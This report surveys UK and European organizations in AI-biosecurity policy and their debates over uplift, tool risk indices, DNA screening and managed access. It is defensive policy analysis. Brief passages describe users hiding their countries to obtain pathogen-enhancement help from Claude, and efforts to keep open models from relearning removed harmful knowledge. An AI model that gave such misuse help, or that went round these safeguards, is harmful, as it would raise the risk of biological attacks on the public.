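# UK and European organizations in AI-biosecurity policy

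## The organizations, the risk and the rules they try to shape

AI-biosecurity policy deals with the risk that artificial intelligence will make it easier to do harm with biology, and with what governments should do about it. Biosecurity is an older and wider field that covers natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. AI affects all three, since software that might help an attacker can also help design a vaccine or detect an outbreak early. In Britain and continental Europe, only a few people advise governments on how AI affects the risk of deliberate attack. They work at a think tank in London, universities in Cambridge and London, research institutes in Geneva and Stockholm, and a Swiss state laboratory in Spiez. Several started at an Oxford institute that closed in 2024.

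The worry about attack is older than today's AI. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) repeated an earlier official judgement that a terrorist group was likely to carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack by 2030. AI increased the worry in 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes these releases. The experts found it hard to judge how far practical obstacles still hold attackers back, and much of the disagreement among the organizations stems from that uncertainty.

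### Two kinds of AI

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on very large amounts of text and other data. The same model can summarize a contract, write code or answer a question about cell culture. Someone who wants to misuse biology could use such a model much as an honest beginner would. Sophie Rose, then senior biosecurity policy adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, explained how in oral evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, transcribed in *Engineering biology* (2024). Experiments fail for reasons that a beginner cannot see. In a university laboratory, the beginner asks a more senior colleague, but people without that help often get stuck. A chatbot that can look at a picture of the results and suggest what went wrong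 could provide that help instead, and it answers immediately, unlike an internet forum.

An AI-enabled biological tool is a specialised model trained on biological data. It might design a new protein or predict the effect of a mutation, and medical researchers use such tools in the search for drugs and vaccines. The fear is that a prediction that helps someone design a vaccine could also help someone who wants to use the virus to cause harm. However, the tool produces only a design, and many AI-generated designs do not work as intended, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Somebody therefore has to make and test them, which takes training and equipment.

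The two kinds of AI therefore seem to help different people. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) published findings from a discussion in which several participants stressed that language models bring biological knowledge and problem-solving to a wider range of users, while others worried more that specialised tools would extend what the most sophisticated actors can do. The means of control differ too. A company that runs a chatbot can refuse a question or close an account, but most biological tools are free for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that found safeguards of any sort in only 3 per cent of 375 tools.

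The line between general-purpose AI and biological tools is getting harder to draw. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, can now operate biological tools for users who could not have run them alone. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, discusses this combination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also classes some biological models as general-purpose AI because they are so adaptable. A law that puts duties on general-purpose models may or may not therefore cover a biological tool, depending on its wording.

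### What AI might add

Uplift is the added chance of success, or saving in time, that a person gets from an AI system compared with the internet and other ordinary sources. If 40 out of 100 people manage to repair a bicycle gear using only the web, and 55 out of another 100 manage it with a chatbot as well, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found just as quickly gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Researchers can hardly run this trial with real weapons, which could break national law or the treaties. They usually give volunteers a harmless substitute task, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue about how far the result applies to real weapons.

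Tacit knowledge is practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A bread recipe, for example, says to knead until the dough is smooth, but the baker knows by touch when that is. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that discussions of biological weapons have often overlooked this kind of skill, and that written instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to be enough without it. But Sundaram suggests that interactive teaching might weaken this barrier, as might laboratory automation, which scientists want for good reasons.

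Something is dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. In biology, peaceful and harmful work look alike for a long time. Rose told the Lords that a would-be attacker's questions may, up to a point, sound like a doctoral student's, so it is hard to train a model to refuse the right ones.

Synthesis screening is when companies that sell made-to-order DNA or RNA to laboratories check both the sequence ordered and the customer. When Rose gave evidence in April 2024, British suppliers had no legal duty to screen and no agreed definition of a dangerous sequence or a legitimate customer. Because screening costs money, a company that skipped it could undercut competitors that did it.

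### From idea to weapon

A weapon takes more than knowledge. Cassidy Nelson and Rose, in *Examining risks at the intersection of AI and bio*, followed the process from malicious intention to deliberate release and asked where AI tools might help along the way. A simplified version has six stages:

1. Intent: a person, group or state decides to do harm and chooses biology as the means.
2. Information: they learn what the work would involve.
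3. Materials: they obtain biological material and equipment.
4. Laboratory work: they get the biology to work on a small scale.
5. Production: they make enough of it and keep it usable.
6. Delivery: they release it.

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the danger AI adds depends on how much it helps across all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker already has the intent and has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of the other five stages. Multiplying these chances gives about a 3 per cent chance of getting through all five. If AI makes success at the information stage certain and changes nothing else, the figure rises to about 6 per cent. If AI instead raises the chance at each of the five stages to 70 per cent, the figure rises to about 17 per cent. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter more than perfect help at one, and a study of a single stage may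 overstate or understate the risk. Real stages are not independent and nobody knows the true figures, so people who agree that chatbots give good information can still reasonably disagree about how dangerous that is.

Much of the argument concerns the move from digital work to the laboratory, which Sundaram calls "a significant pinch point". Piers Millett, head of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which has built a free screening tool, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the authorities have a much better chance of stopping an attacker at that point than while the work is still digital. Intent gets less attention, but Sundaram raises the possibility that AI-shaped propaganda could make biological weapons seem more useful or necessary than they do now. That would affect the first stage, intent, and no test of laboratory skill would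 detect it.

### The organizations

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank in Whitehall. In 2024 it had three policy teams, on biosecurity, AI and risk management. Among other things, it advises ministries, critiques draft policy and, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, helps place experts inside government. A large part of its money comes from one American philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* records a grant of £4 million over three years and a promise to match up to £3 million more from other donors.

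The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is part of the University of Cambridge. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, the philosopher Huw Price, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded it in 2012 to study threats to human survival. It too relies on donors, and by June 2022 it had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic body in the same field. CSER's staff publish academic research and bring officials and scientists together, recently in a series of seminars on AI and the life sciences.

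Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up in 2005, also relied largely on philanthropic money. It closed in April 2024. It matters here mainly for its former members, several of whom moved into policy work, including Nelson, now CLTR's director of biosecurity policy. The circle is small; when Rose appeared before the Lords committee, Rees, who sits in the House as Lord Rees of Ludlow, asked the first question.

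The disarmament researchers belong to an older tradition that developed around treaties between states. In London they work mainly at King's College, on university posts and research grants. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva is an autonomous institute within the United Nations. Governments provide most of its money through voluntary contributions, and diplomats are its main audience. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent foundation rather than an intergovernmental body. The Swedish state established it in 1966 and still pays a substantial part of its budget. SIPRI advises governments and international bodies on arms control.

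Spiez Laboratory is Switzerland's government-funded institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and is part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection. Its scientists do laboratory work and advise Swiss officials. It also hosts a regular conference where researchers and diplomats discuss new technology.

Donors with an interest in extreme risks fund much of the work at CLTR and CSER, and states fund most of the work in Geneva, Stockholm and Spiez. This probably affects which questions get staff, though it does not make anybody's analysis wrong.

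### Where they seek influence

The British groups' most immediate target is the Biological Security Strategy, the government's 2023 plan to make the country resilient to natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats by 2030. Its four parts are "understand", "prevent", "detect" and "respond". It also created a Biosecurity Leadership Council to link ministers with scientists and companies, and the Lords committee understood both Rose and Millett to be members. AI has since become a higher priority. In its latest progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the Starmer government planned to decide within a year whether to make its screening guidance statutory, and to consider options for legislating on the dual-use risks of AI in biology. Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister, so those decisions now fall to his government.

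The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the British government body that tests advanced AI models, some of them before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff, from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Outside groups can try to influence what it tests for; CLTR, for instance, has urged it to fund research on safeguards for biological tools. AISI has outlasted its parent ministry, whose work ministers divided among three departments in 2026, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. In October 2026 the government added an AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments,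 according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the funders, so Anthropic is paying into a government biosecurity project while another government body tests its models.

The disarmament researchers start with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological or toxin weapons, and in effect may not use them. In March 2025 it had 188 parties and nine states remained outside, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’*. The ban depends on purpose rather than on particular germs or techniques, so a weapon designed with AI is as illegal as any other. But the treaty has no verification system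 or inspectors to detect violations, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent technical secretariat, which is already studying AI. Member states have been negotiating over how to strengthen the BWC but have not yet reached a final agreement. They will hold their next review conference in 2027.

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for the effects of AI spreading through society and the economy.) In 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that explains how providers can meet these duties. People from outside the EU can also advise on the Act. CLTR reported in GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for biosecurity groups, that Nelson had been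 appointed to the European Commission's scientific panel under the Act.

### Where the views part

CLTR and many of the former Oxford researchers think governments should act early on both AI models and the supply of synthetic DNA, even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Researchers at CSER share this concern with extreme harm but put more weight on who would want a biological weapon, and on the skills and institutions around the technology. Disarmament specialists start from states and the norm against biological weapons, and treat AI as one of many scientific changes that the BWC has to keep up with. Some British and European scholars doubt that a lack of information was ever what stopped most would-be attackers, so they also doubt that AI changes very much.

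These positions overlap, and some people hold parts of more than one. The positions differ on whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills, a question that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as unresolved, and on which of the six stages is the real obstacle. They also differ on whether lone attackers are a greater threat than state weapons programmes, and on whether governments can rely on companies to submit to testing voluntarily or must require it by law.

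## What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues and recommends

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wants governments to act on AI and biology before the evidence is conclusive, because conclusive evidence would probably be an attack. Richard Moulange, then CLTR's AI-biosecurity policy manager, said in a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that everyone would like better data. The closest thing to it, he said, is classified information on foiled plots, which few people outside governments can see.

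Delaying regulation also does more harm with biological tools than with chatbots, because a rule introduced after a tool's release can do little to control it. CLTR's partner in much of this work is RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute RAND. RAND Europe researcher Sana Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that nobody can recall a tool once its developer has released it openly, and that many tools need only modest computing power and public data to build.

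In CLTR's early writing, Nelson and Rose warned that, without careful study, people could overstate the threat as easily as miss it. Besides tracing the path from intention to release, they sorted AI-enabled biological tools by their capabilities, how mature those capabilities were and which uses carried a high risk of misuse. They hoped officials could then watch a few worrying capabilities and leave the rest of the science alone. Moulange thinks only a small part of the science is worrying. He struggles to see how his own doctoral work, which used AI to study breast cancer, is relevant to weapons. He expects restrictions to fall mainly on a few virologists, who he admits may feel them keenly.

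### The 2024 recommendations

By 2024, governments and companies had begun to test large language models for biological risk, but specialised tools had received much less attention. John Halstead criticised this gap too in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), another research group, and suggested that the specialised tools might be the greater danger. CLTR's *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, made three recommendations in response to the gap.

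1. The AI Safety Institute, as it then was, should regularly assess the risks from biological tools by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts. The paper's four authors did not think that direct testing, which is central to the oversight of chatbots, was yet practical for these tools.
2. The institute and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, should pay for research on technical safeguards. A tool might refuse to produce a harmful sequence, for example, or reserve some functions for approved users.
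3. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) should write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily, while it looked for other ways to encourage compliance.

Smith and colleagues preferred guidelines to regulation because nobody yet understood the risks or possible remedies well enough to decide what a law should cover. That was a reasonable worry, since a law covering all AI trained on biological data would apply to much cancer research. They also argued that the three measures would be useful whatever happened next, because officials would learn which tools mattered and which safeguards worked, which they would need to know if they later decided to legislate.

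The weak point is relying on developers' goodwill. Many developers of these tools are academics, and Moulange notes that journals often require them to release their work openly. A developer who withholds something may lose a publication, while others get the security benefit. Few biological tools had any safeguards in 2025, so voluntary restraint has not spread far.

### How the Global Risk Index works

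RAND Europe and CLTR created the Global Risk Index, which is close to the assessment that CLTR had asked the government to carry out. Zakaria describes the six steps they followed.

1. The researchers defined eight categories of tool. They include protein engineering, vaccine design, the prediction of a pathogen's properties and the automation of experiments.
2. They searched for tools in each category. The literature yielded 890, experts suggested 196 more and a targeted search added 45, which made 1,131.
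3. They narrowed these to 367 tools that might be at the frontier of capability, and then to 57. They chose the 57 to cover a range of tasks, technical designs and abilities relevant to misuse.
4. They described the whole field: when developers had released the tools, in which countries, and where on the path to a weapon each kind of tool might matter.
5. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities, and on its maturity and availability.
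6. They combined the scores into one composite for each tool, which placed it in one of three bands.

Thirteen tools (23 per cent) were rated "Red", the top band, for which the researchers recommend action. Another 15 (26 per cent) were rated "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

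Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a list of tools would soon be out of date. Because the tools came from 24 countries, a British law would reach only some of the developers. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that eight of the 13 Red tools are open source. That number could partly reflect the method, if easy availability raises a tool's score. But according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, RAND and CLTR also found no correlation between openness and potential for misuse, so developers do not seem to be holding back the riskier tools.

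The 23 per cent is a share of 57 tools that the researchers picked because they looked advanced, so it does not mean that a quarter of biological AI is dangerous. The 13 tools are only about 1 per cent of the 1,131 in the search, but that figure may be too low, because nobody scored the other 1,074. With so few tools scored, moving three between bands changes the 23 per cent by about five percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the 23 per cent to a wide audience, but this is not independent confirmation, because Moulange contributed to that report on the same subject.

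A more serious limit is that the scores rest on expert judgement, not on measurements of what people achieved with the tools. Experts who read the same literature may share the same mistakes, and a tool that looks impressive in a journal may produce designs that fail in the laboratory. Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools deserve closer study, and recommends urgent testing of the priority ones, including attempts to misuse them under controlled conditions. A Red rating is therefore best read as a reason to examine a tool first, not as a measure of how much uplift it would give a real attacker. A powerful tool that few people can get and a weaker one that anybody can download might also end up with similar composite scores, though they call for different responses. Zakaria's presentation does not give the weights used in the composite.

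The index also does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) needed such a list for *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a research hackathon paper on which British and American rules apply to protein-engineering tools, the category in which the index found most need for immediate action. They had to build a substitute from a public database, and they acknowledge that it lacks several influential tools. They found four relevant British documents, none of which creates an enforceable duty at the moment a tool produces a design.

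Manlangit and colleagues think the names were left out deliberately, because a ranking of the most misusable tools could help people choose which to misuse. They left names out too. That seems right to me as a precaution, but it has a drawback.

Outside researchers cannot rescore the same tools to see whether they agree with the results. RAND and CLTR could partly address this by letting vetted outsiders repeat the scoring confidentially.

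### What the Risk Index Observatory adds

RAND describes existing assessments, including its own, as mostly static, and it is building the Risk Index Observatory to monitor tools continuously. Automated web searches will eventually look for new tools in near real time. A language model trained for the subject will help with the initial sorting by processing technical descriptions, and experts will then review the tools that seem important. The public will see summaries and charts on a website, while trusted governments will get detailed assessments and early warnings.

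The observatory will also offer developers a calculator that estimates a model's risk from its characteristics and planned form of release, and suggests voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result does not certify that a model is safe. The calculator could still be useful to a small academic group that has no biosecurity adviser and would otherwise never consider the risk.

This should address how quickly the index goes out of date. It does less to reduce the reliance on judgement, because the results will still be opinions about technical descriptions, even if the sorting is faster. Independent checking will remain difficult because only governments will receive the detailed assessments.

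### Moulange's argument about partly skilled people

The index assesses which tools are dangerous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in January 2026, Moulange argues about who would gain from these tools and from chatbots. The host, Rob Wiblin, notes that Moulange has since gone on secondment to the British government and that Moulange's views are his own. Wiblin also disclosed that his wife works at CLTR, though he raised most of the objections below himself.

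The Centre argues that companies and policymakers have built their tests and safety thresholds around novices, while AI gives more help to people who already have some training, as recent trials suggest. It also argues that some of these trained people will want to cause mass harm. If all of these claims are true, the usual tests could miss the people who pose the greatest risk.

The claim about novices fits the AI companies best. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which state how dangerous a model must be before they add stronger safeguards. Many set the threshold at the point where a model could meaningfully help a non-expert build a known biological threat. Moulange suspects they chose this partly for convenience, because undergraduates are cheaper and more plentiful as test subjects than people with doctorates. The companies give a better reason, which is that novices have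 the most room to improve, so uplift should show up in them first. Moulange replies that people also need enough skill to use the help. For example, a coding assistant does more for a working software engineer than for someone who has never programmed. He wants tests on novices to continue, but alongside tests on experts.

His complaint does not apply to the whole field. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed in early 2026 already worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

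The claim that attackers in the middle of the skill range gain most from AI comes from a 2024 CLTR paper that Moulange co-wrote. It divided possible attackers into novices, highly capable individuals and three levels of group, from somewhat to highly capable. A highly capable individual might have a doctorate in one relevant field and little knowledge of the others. The most capable groups, such as the Soviet weapons programme, could already do terrible things without AI, and novices would probably fail even with it. Wiblin suggested picturing this as an S-shaped curve, with skill along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a small gain in skill raises the chance of success most there.

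Suppose three people attempt the same laboratory task, and AI increases each person's skill by the same amount.

| Person | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| Partly trained | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Expert | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

The partly trained person gains by far the most, but the beginner's chance has more than doubled, and there are many more beginners. Beginners account for more of the added danger if those who want to do harm outnumber partly trained people who want the same by more than about 22 to one. Wiblin raised the point about numbers, and Moulange answered by saying where uplift per person is greatest, which does not settle which group adds more danger. A government needs to know both the uplift per person and how many people in each group want to do harm.

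Wiblin also objected that the steep part of the curve moves with the difficulty of the task. For the simplest attacks, novices might gain most, while for work at the edge of science only a state or a top laboratory would be close enough to benefit. Moulange agreed, so his claim holds for tasks of moderate difficulty. He remains deeply worried about what AI could do for state programmes, especially those that have not yet matched the Soviet Union's capabilities.

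Moulange's main evidence is a test in which AI models beat virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, and trials by Anthropic in which biologists with advanced training did better with newer models. He concedes that the trials were small and that a written test cannot measure hands-on skill. Trials that give trained people and novices different tasks and different models also cannot establish that trained people gain more.

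The step about intent is the hardest to defend. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so skill plainly does not create the wish to kill. Moulange replies that intent is low but not zero. The Soviet Union prepared biological weapons for use in a major war, and terrorist groups have tried to make them and failed, sometimes through mistakes that he thinks a current AI model could correct. He also cites testimony to a US Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use such weapons strategically, though outsiders cannot check those records. He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent, but expected it to rise a lot within a few years.

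Moulange worries that an expert in one field could use AI agents to do the parts of a project outside that field, where advice alone might not be enough. But the more of the work an agent does, the less its user needs to know. If agents keep improving, novices could move onto the steep part of the curve, and the companies' original threshold would seem more reasonable than Moulange suggests.

### What CLTR has asked for since 2025

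The clearest change since 2024 concerns synthesis screening. In October 2023 CLTR ran a workshop for DSIT on the practical obstacles to screening, and Nelson and Rose wrote it up. In December 2025 CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis that found mandatory screening would be worthwhile even if Britain acted alone. Moulange, who did not work on the analysis, reads it as support for a legal duty to screen.

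The usual objection is that a dangerous customer would order from a country without such a law. Moulange says the analysis allowed for this by assuming that Britain accounts for only a very small share of the world's orders. He adds that screening is a poor defence against states, which can usually make their own DNA, but a better one against skilled individuals in ordinary laboratories. Their colleagues might become suspicious if they suddenly switched to an unfamiliar foreign supplier. If other large markets passed similar laws, suppliers would also have a strong commercial reason to screen.

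The size of the benefit is less certain. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis, apparently CLTR's, that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Wiblin recalled that the margin of error might include a net loss if Britain acted alone. Any such figure also depends on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Ministers have not committed themselves, but Lord Vallance told Parliament in a written answer, *Genetics* (2026), that DSIT had invited CLTR to present the analysis to officials and to an advisory panel on which CLTR sits. DSIT and RAND Europe have also surveyed users of synthetic DNA about screening policy. RAND's parallel study, *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and an EU-wide legal mandate.

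The measures Moulange requests for AI itself remain largely voluntary. He wants developers of the most advanced biological AI tools to assess the risks before building a tool and again before releasing it, instead of publishing everything by default. This is close to the 2024 guidelines. It makes sense to treat AI tools differently from DNA purchases, because a purchase is a definite event that a law can describe, while it is still hard to define which AI tools are dangerous.

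Moulange wants the government to have emergency powers over AI in reserve. CLTR's AI team reviewed the legal powers that British ministers could use in an AI emergency and found almost none of them relevant. Moulange sees little point in copying the duties that the EU and California already impose on AI companies. Emergency powers would add something those laws lack and would burden companies less in normal times.

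For chatbots, Moulange mainly wants what he calls managed access. Companies keep versions of their models without the usual refusals for testing, and he wants them to share these versions with vetted people who develop vaccines or disease surveillance. He would also give these people new models before their public release. Some of the vetting could rely on existing security clearances. Wiblin objected that such controls would help only temporarily, since open models will eventually catch up. Moulange does not accept that governments will always allow the most powerful systems to circulate freely, but he is pessimistic about safeguards on models that anyone can download and modify. He proposes a concentrated effort of perhaps 12 months to make such safeguards work, and says policymakers should stop counting on them if it fails.

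Moulange also asked companies to report attempts at chemical and biological misuse, as they already do for cyberattacks. Anthropic has since done something close to this, disclosing five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). These cases show that people make such requests, but give little evidence of whether those people could have carried out the work. Moulange also complained that neither companies nor policymakers had thought hard enough about agents that build their own biological tools. A July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum addresses part of that problem, covering the creation of tools as well as their use.

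Of his requests, Moulange is most enthusiastic about "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people instead of only restricting those that might harm them. *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (Moulange, 2025) called for a more specific strategy because few of the many people who praised the idea had said how to do it. His favourite technologies include monitoring sewage for unfamiliar genetic material, better methods of tracing an engineered pathogen to its maker, and vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses. Wiblin pointed out that a capable attacker could look for a virus that the vaccine misses. Moulange answered that such a vaccine would still remove much of the risk, and that defenders can choose to develop vaccine-design tools before more general ones.

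In January 2026 he thought this work had barely begun. Governments are often the only buyers of equipment kept for emergencies, and he found that AI companies talked about biodefence more than they funded it. The Cabinet Office's AI Biosecurity Lab, which companies are helping to fund, partly addresses that complaint.

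## Where Oxford's biosecurity researchers went

Cassidy Nelson, CLTR's director of biosecurity policy, came from a small team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Other former FHI researchers now run a DNA-screening organization or hand out grants, and one has advised the Cabinet Office. FHI closed in April 2024, but most of them had already found their new posts.

### Biosecurity at FHI

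FHI had discussed engineered disease since its early years, but it lacked specialists. In 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy gave it £88,922 for biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), the grant helped FHI hire Piers Millett, who had spent much of his career at the United Nations working on the BWC. Open Philanthropy (2017) was concerned that FHI had little experience of policy work and that its limited technical knowledge of biotechnology might hurt its credibility. The funder nevertheless awarded FHI as a whole up to £13.4 million in 2018, partly to keep and attract biosecurity researchers.

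Andrew Snyder-Beattie, director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute, built its biosecurity programme, and Nelson later co-led the team. The institute's *Biosecurity Research Group* page lists the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Synthetic Biology Leadership Council among the bodies its researchers advised.

One of the team's papers proposed that laboratories doing risky influenza research should buy liability insurance, so that they would factor in the cost of a possible accident when planning the work. Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Information hazards in biotechnology*, argued that security rules designed for biological materials deal poorly with dangerous information. They wanted scientists to consider, before starting an experiment, how much the results would help good and bad actors. Nelson and the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg described biological risk as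 a chain running from a bad intention to a release, much like the one Nelson and Rose later described at CLTR. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also uses this chain, while questioning some of the claims about AI.

### Why the team put extinction first

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, accepted that a disease was unlikely to kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations and defeat every countermeasure, and evolution tends to work against germs that are both very deadly and very contagious. They feared that biotechnology might one day remove that natural limit, and that a state or an apocalyptic group might take advantage. They estimated the risk in three ways:

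- They took a survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 at 2 per cent, against 0.05 per cent for a natural one.
- They started from a published estimate of the chance that risky virus research would cause a pandemic, and scaled it up to cover the whole world and deliberate misuse. Assuming that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, they got a yearly risk between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.
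- They extrapolated from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks and wars, in which enormous events are rare but account for most of the deaths. This gave a yearly risk of about 1.4 in a million from terrorism and 0.5 in a million from biological warfare.

The survey's 2 per cent works out at roughly 0.02 per cent a year, which is more than 100 times the highest of the other estimates and more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that the survey was probably unreliable, and called their own figure of one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary". But they did not find the uncertainty reassuring, because a best guess that is already close to zero is more likely to be too low than too high. Historical data also leave out the possibility that weapons will become much easier to make.

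Even so, the case for putting extinction first depends heavily on how much weight future people get. With about seven billion people alive, the lower estimates imply roughly 110 to 10,000 expected deaths a year, comparable to many ordinary public-health problems. The benefit is vastly larger if the calculation includes everyone who might live later. Someone who gives those future lives less weight could accept all the estimates and still spend the money on ordinary outbreaks.

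By 2020 the team was making policy proposals to government. In *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, Nelson and Lewis (2020) called for a body that would treat biological weapons as a security challenge comparable to nuclear weapons. They thought states would pose a growing share of the danger but received too little attention compared with terrorists. AI hardly appears in the proposal, apart from a footnote about using machine learning to detect genetic engineering.

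### The closure and the earlier departures

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy for FHI's decline. The faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, admits that his history is not unbiased. In Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, complains that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". According to FHI's founder, Nick Bostrom, the university's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

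The quarrel affected work on disease. Ough reports that the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a Covid-19 forecasting project worldwide, and a donor offered to pay for it. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. Sandberg also says that FHI eventually lost its lead researchers because of the freeze, so the freeze, rather than the closure, may have caused some of the departures.

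Snyder-Beattie left FHI well before it closed. He spent five years there before joining Open Philanthropy, according to the funder's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* profile. He was already publishing from FHI in 2017, so he must have left by about 2022. He now leads the biosecurity programme at the same funder, renamed Coefficient Giving, and has directed more than $200 million in grants, according to its *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* page. Damon Binder, a senior researcher on his team, also worked at FHI.

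NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, named Millett the first executive director of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) while he was still a senior research fellow at FHI. According to the announcement, he was to attend a G7 meeting in Berlin that week, which suggests he was appointed in 2022, when Germany chaired the group. He also had a consultancy and a senior post at iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, so he did not depend on FHI alone.

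Before joining CLTR, Nelson worked with Millett, Gregory Lewis and others on *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on British resilience that FHI wrote with CLTR. *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy* is undated but mentions Sophie Rose as a colleague, and Rose had been at CLTR for about two years by April 2024. Nelson and Rose also wrote up CLTR's October 2023 screening workshop. Nelson therefore probably moved in 2022 or 2023, during the freeze.

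Jonas Sandbrink had also moved on by June 2023, when a paper of his listed only Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine as his affiliation. According to his European Leadership Network profile, he previously worked at FHI and has since advised the Cabinet Office on biological security and Google DeepMind on biosecurity. Where Lewis went is less clear. The Org's profile of Gregory Lewis lists an October 2017 start at FHI and mentions work as a forecaster, but it still describes Lewis as a doctoral scholar at the institute.

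Oxford still has researchers in the field, mostly in the sciences. Oliver Crook leads a group in protein chemistry and machine learning that also works on biosecurity. The computer scientist Yarin Gal and colleagues, including some at the AI Security Institute, removed harmful knowledge from the training data of an open language model. According to Christ Church's *Professor Gal and colleagues make major advance in open-source AI safety*, the resulting models resist later attempts to add that knowledge back. This addresses a problem that made Moulange pessimistic about safeguards on models that anyone can modify.

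### Sandbrink's distinction

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gave the field a distinction it still uses, between large language models and biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for AI-enabled biological tools that produce new designs. He argued that language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse by bringing existing knowledge to more people, while design tools mainly increase the worst harm that a skilled group could do. Together they might make more dangerous capabilities available to more people.

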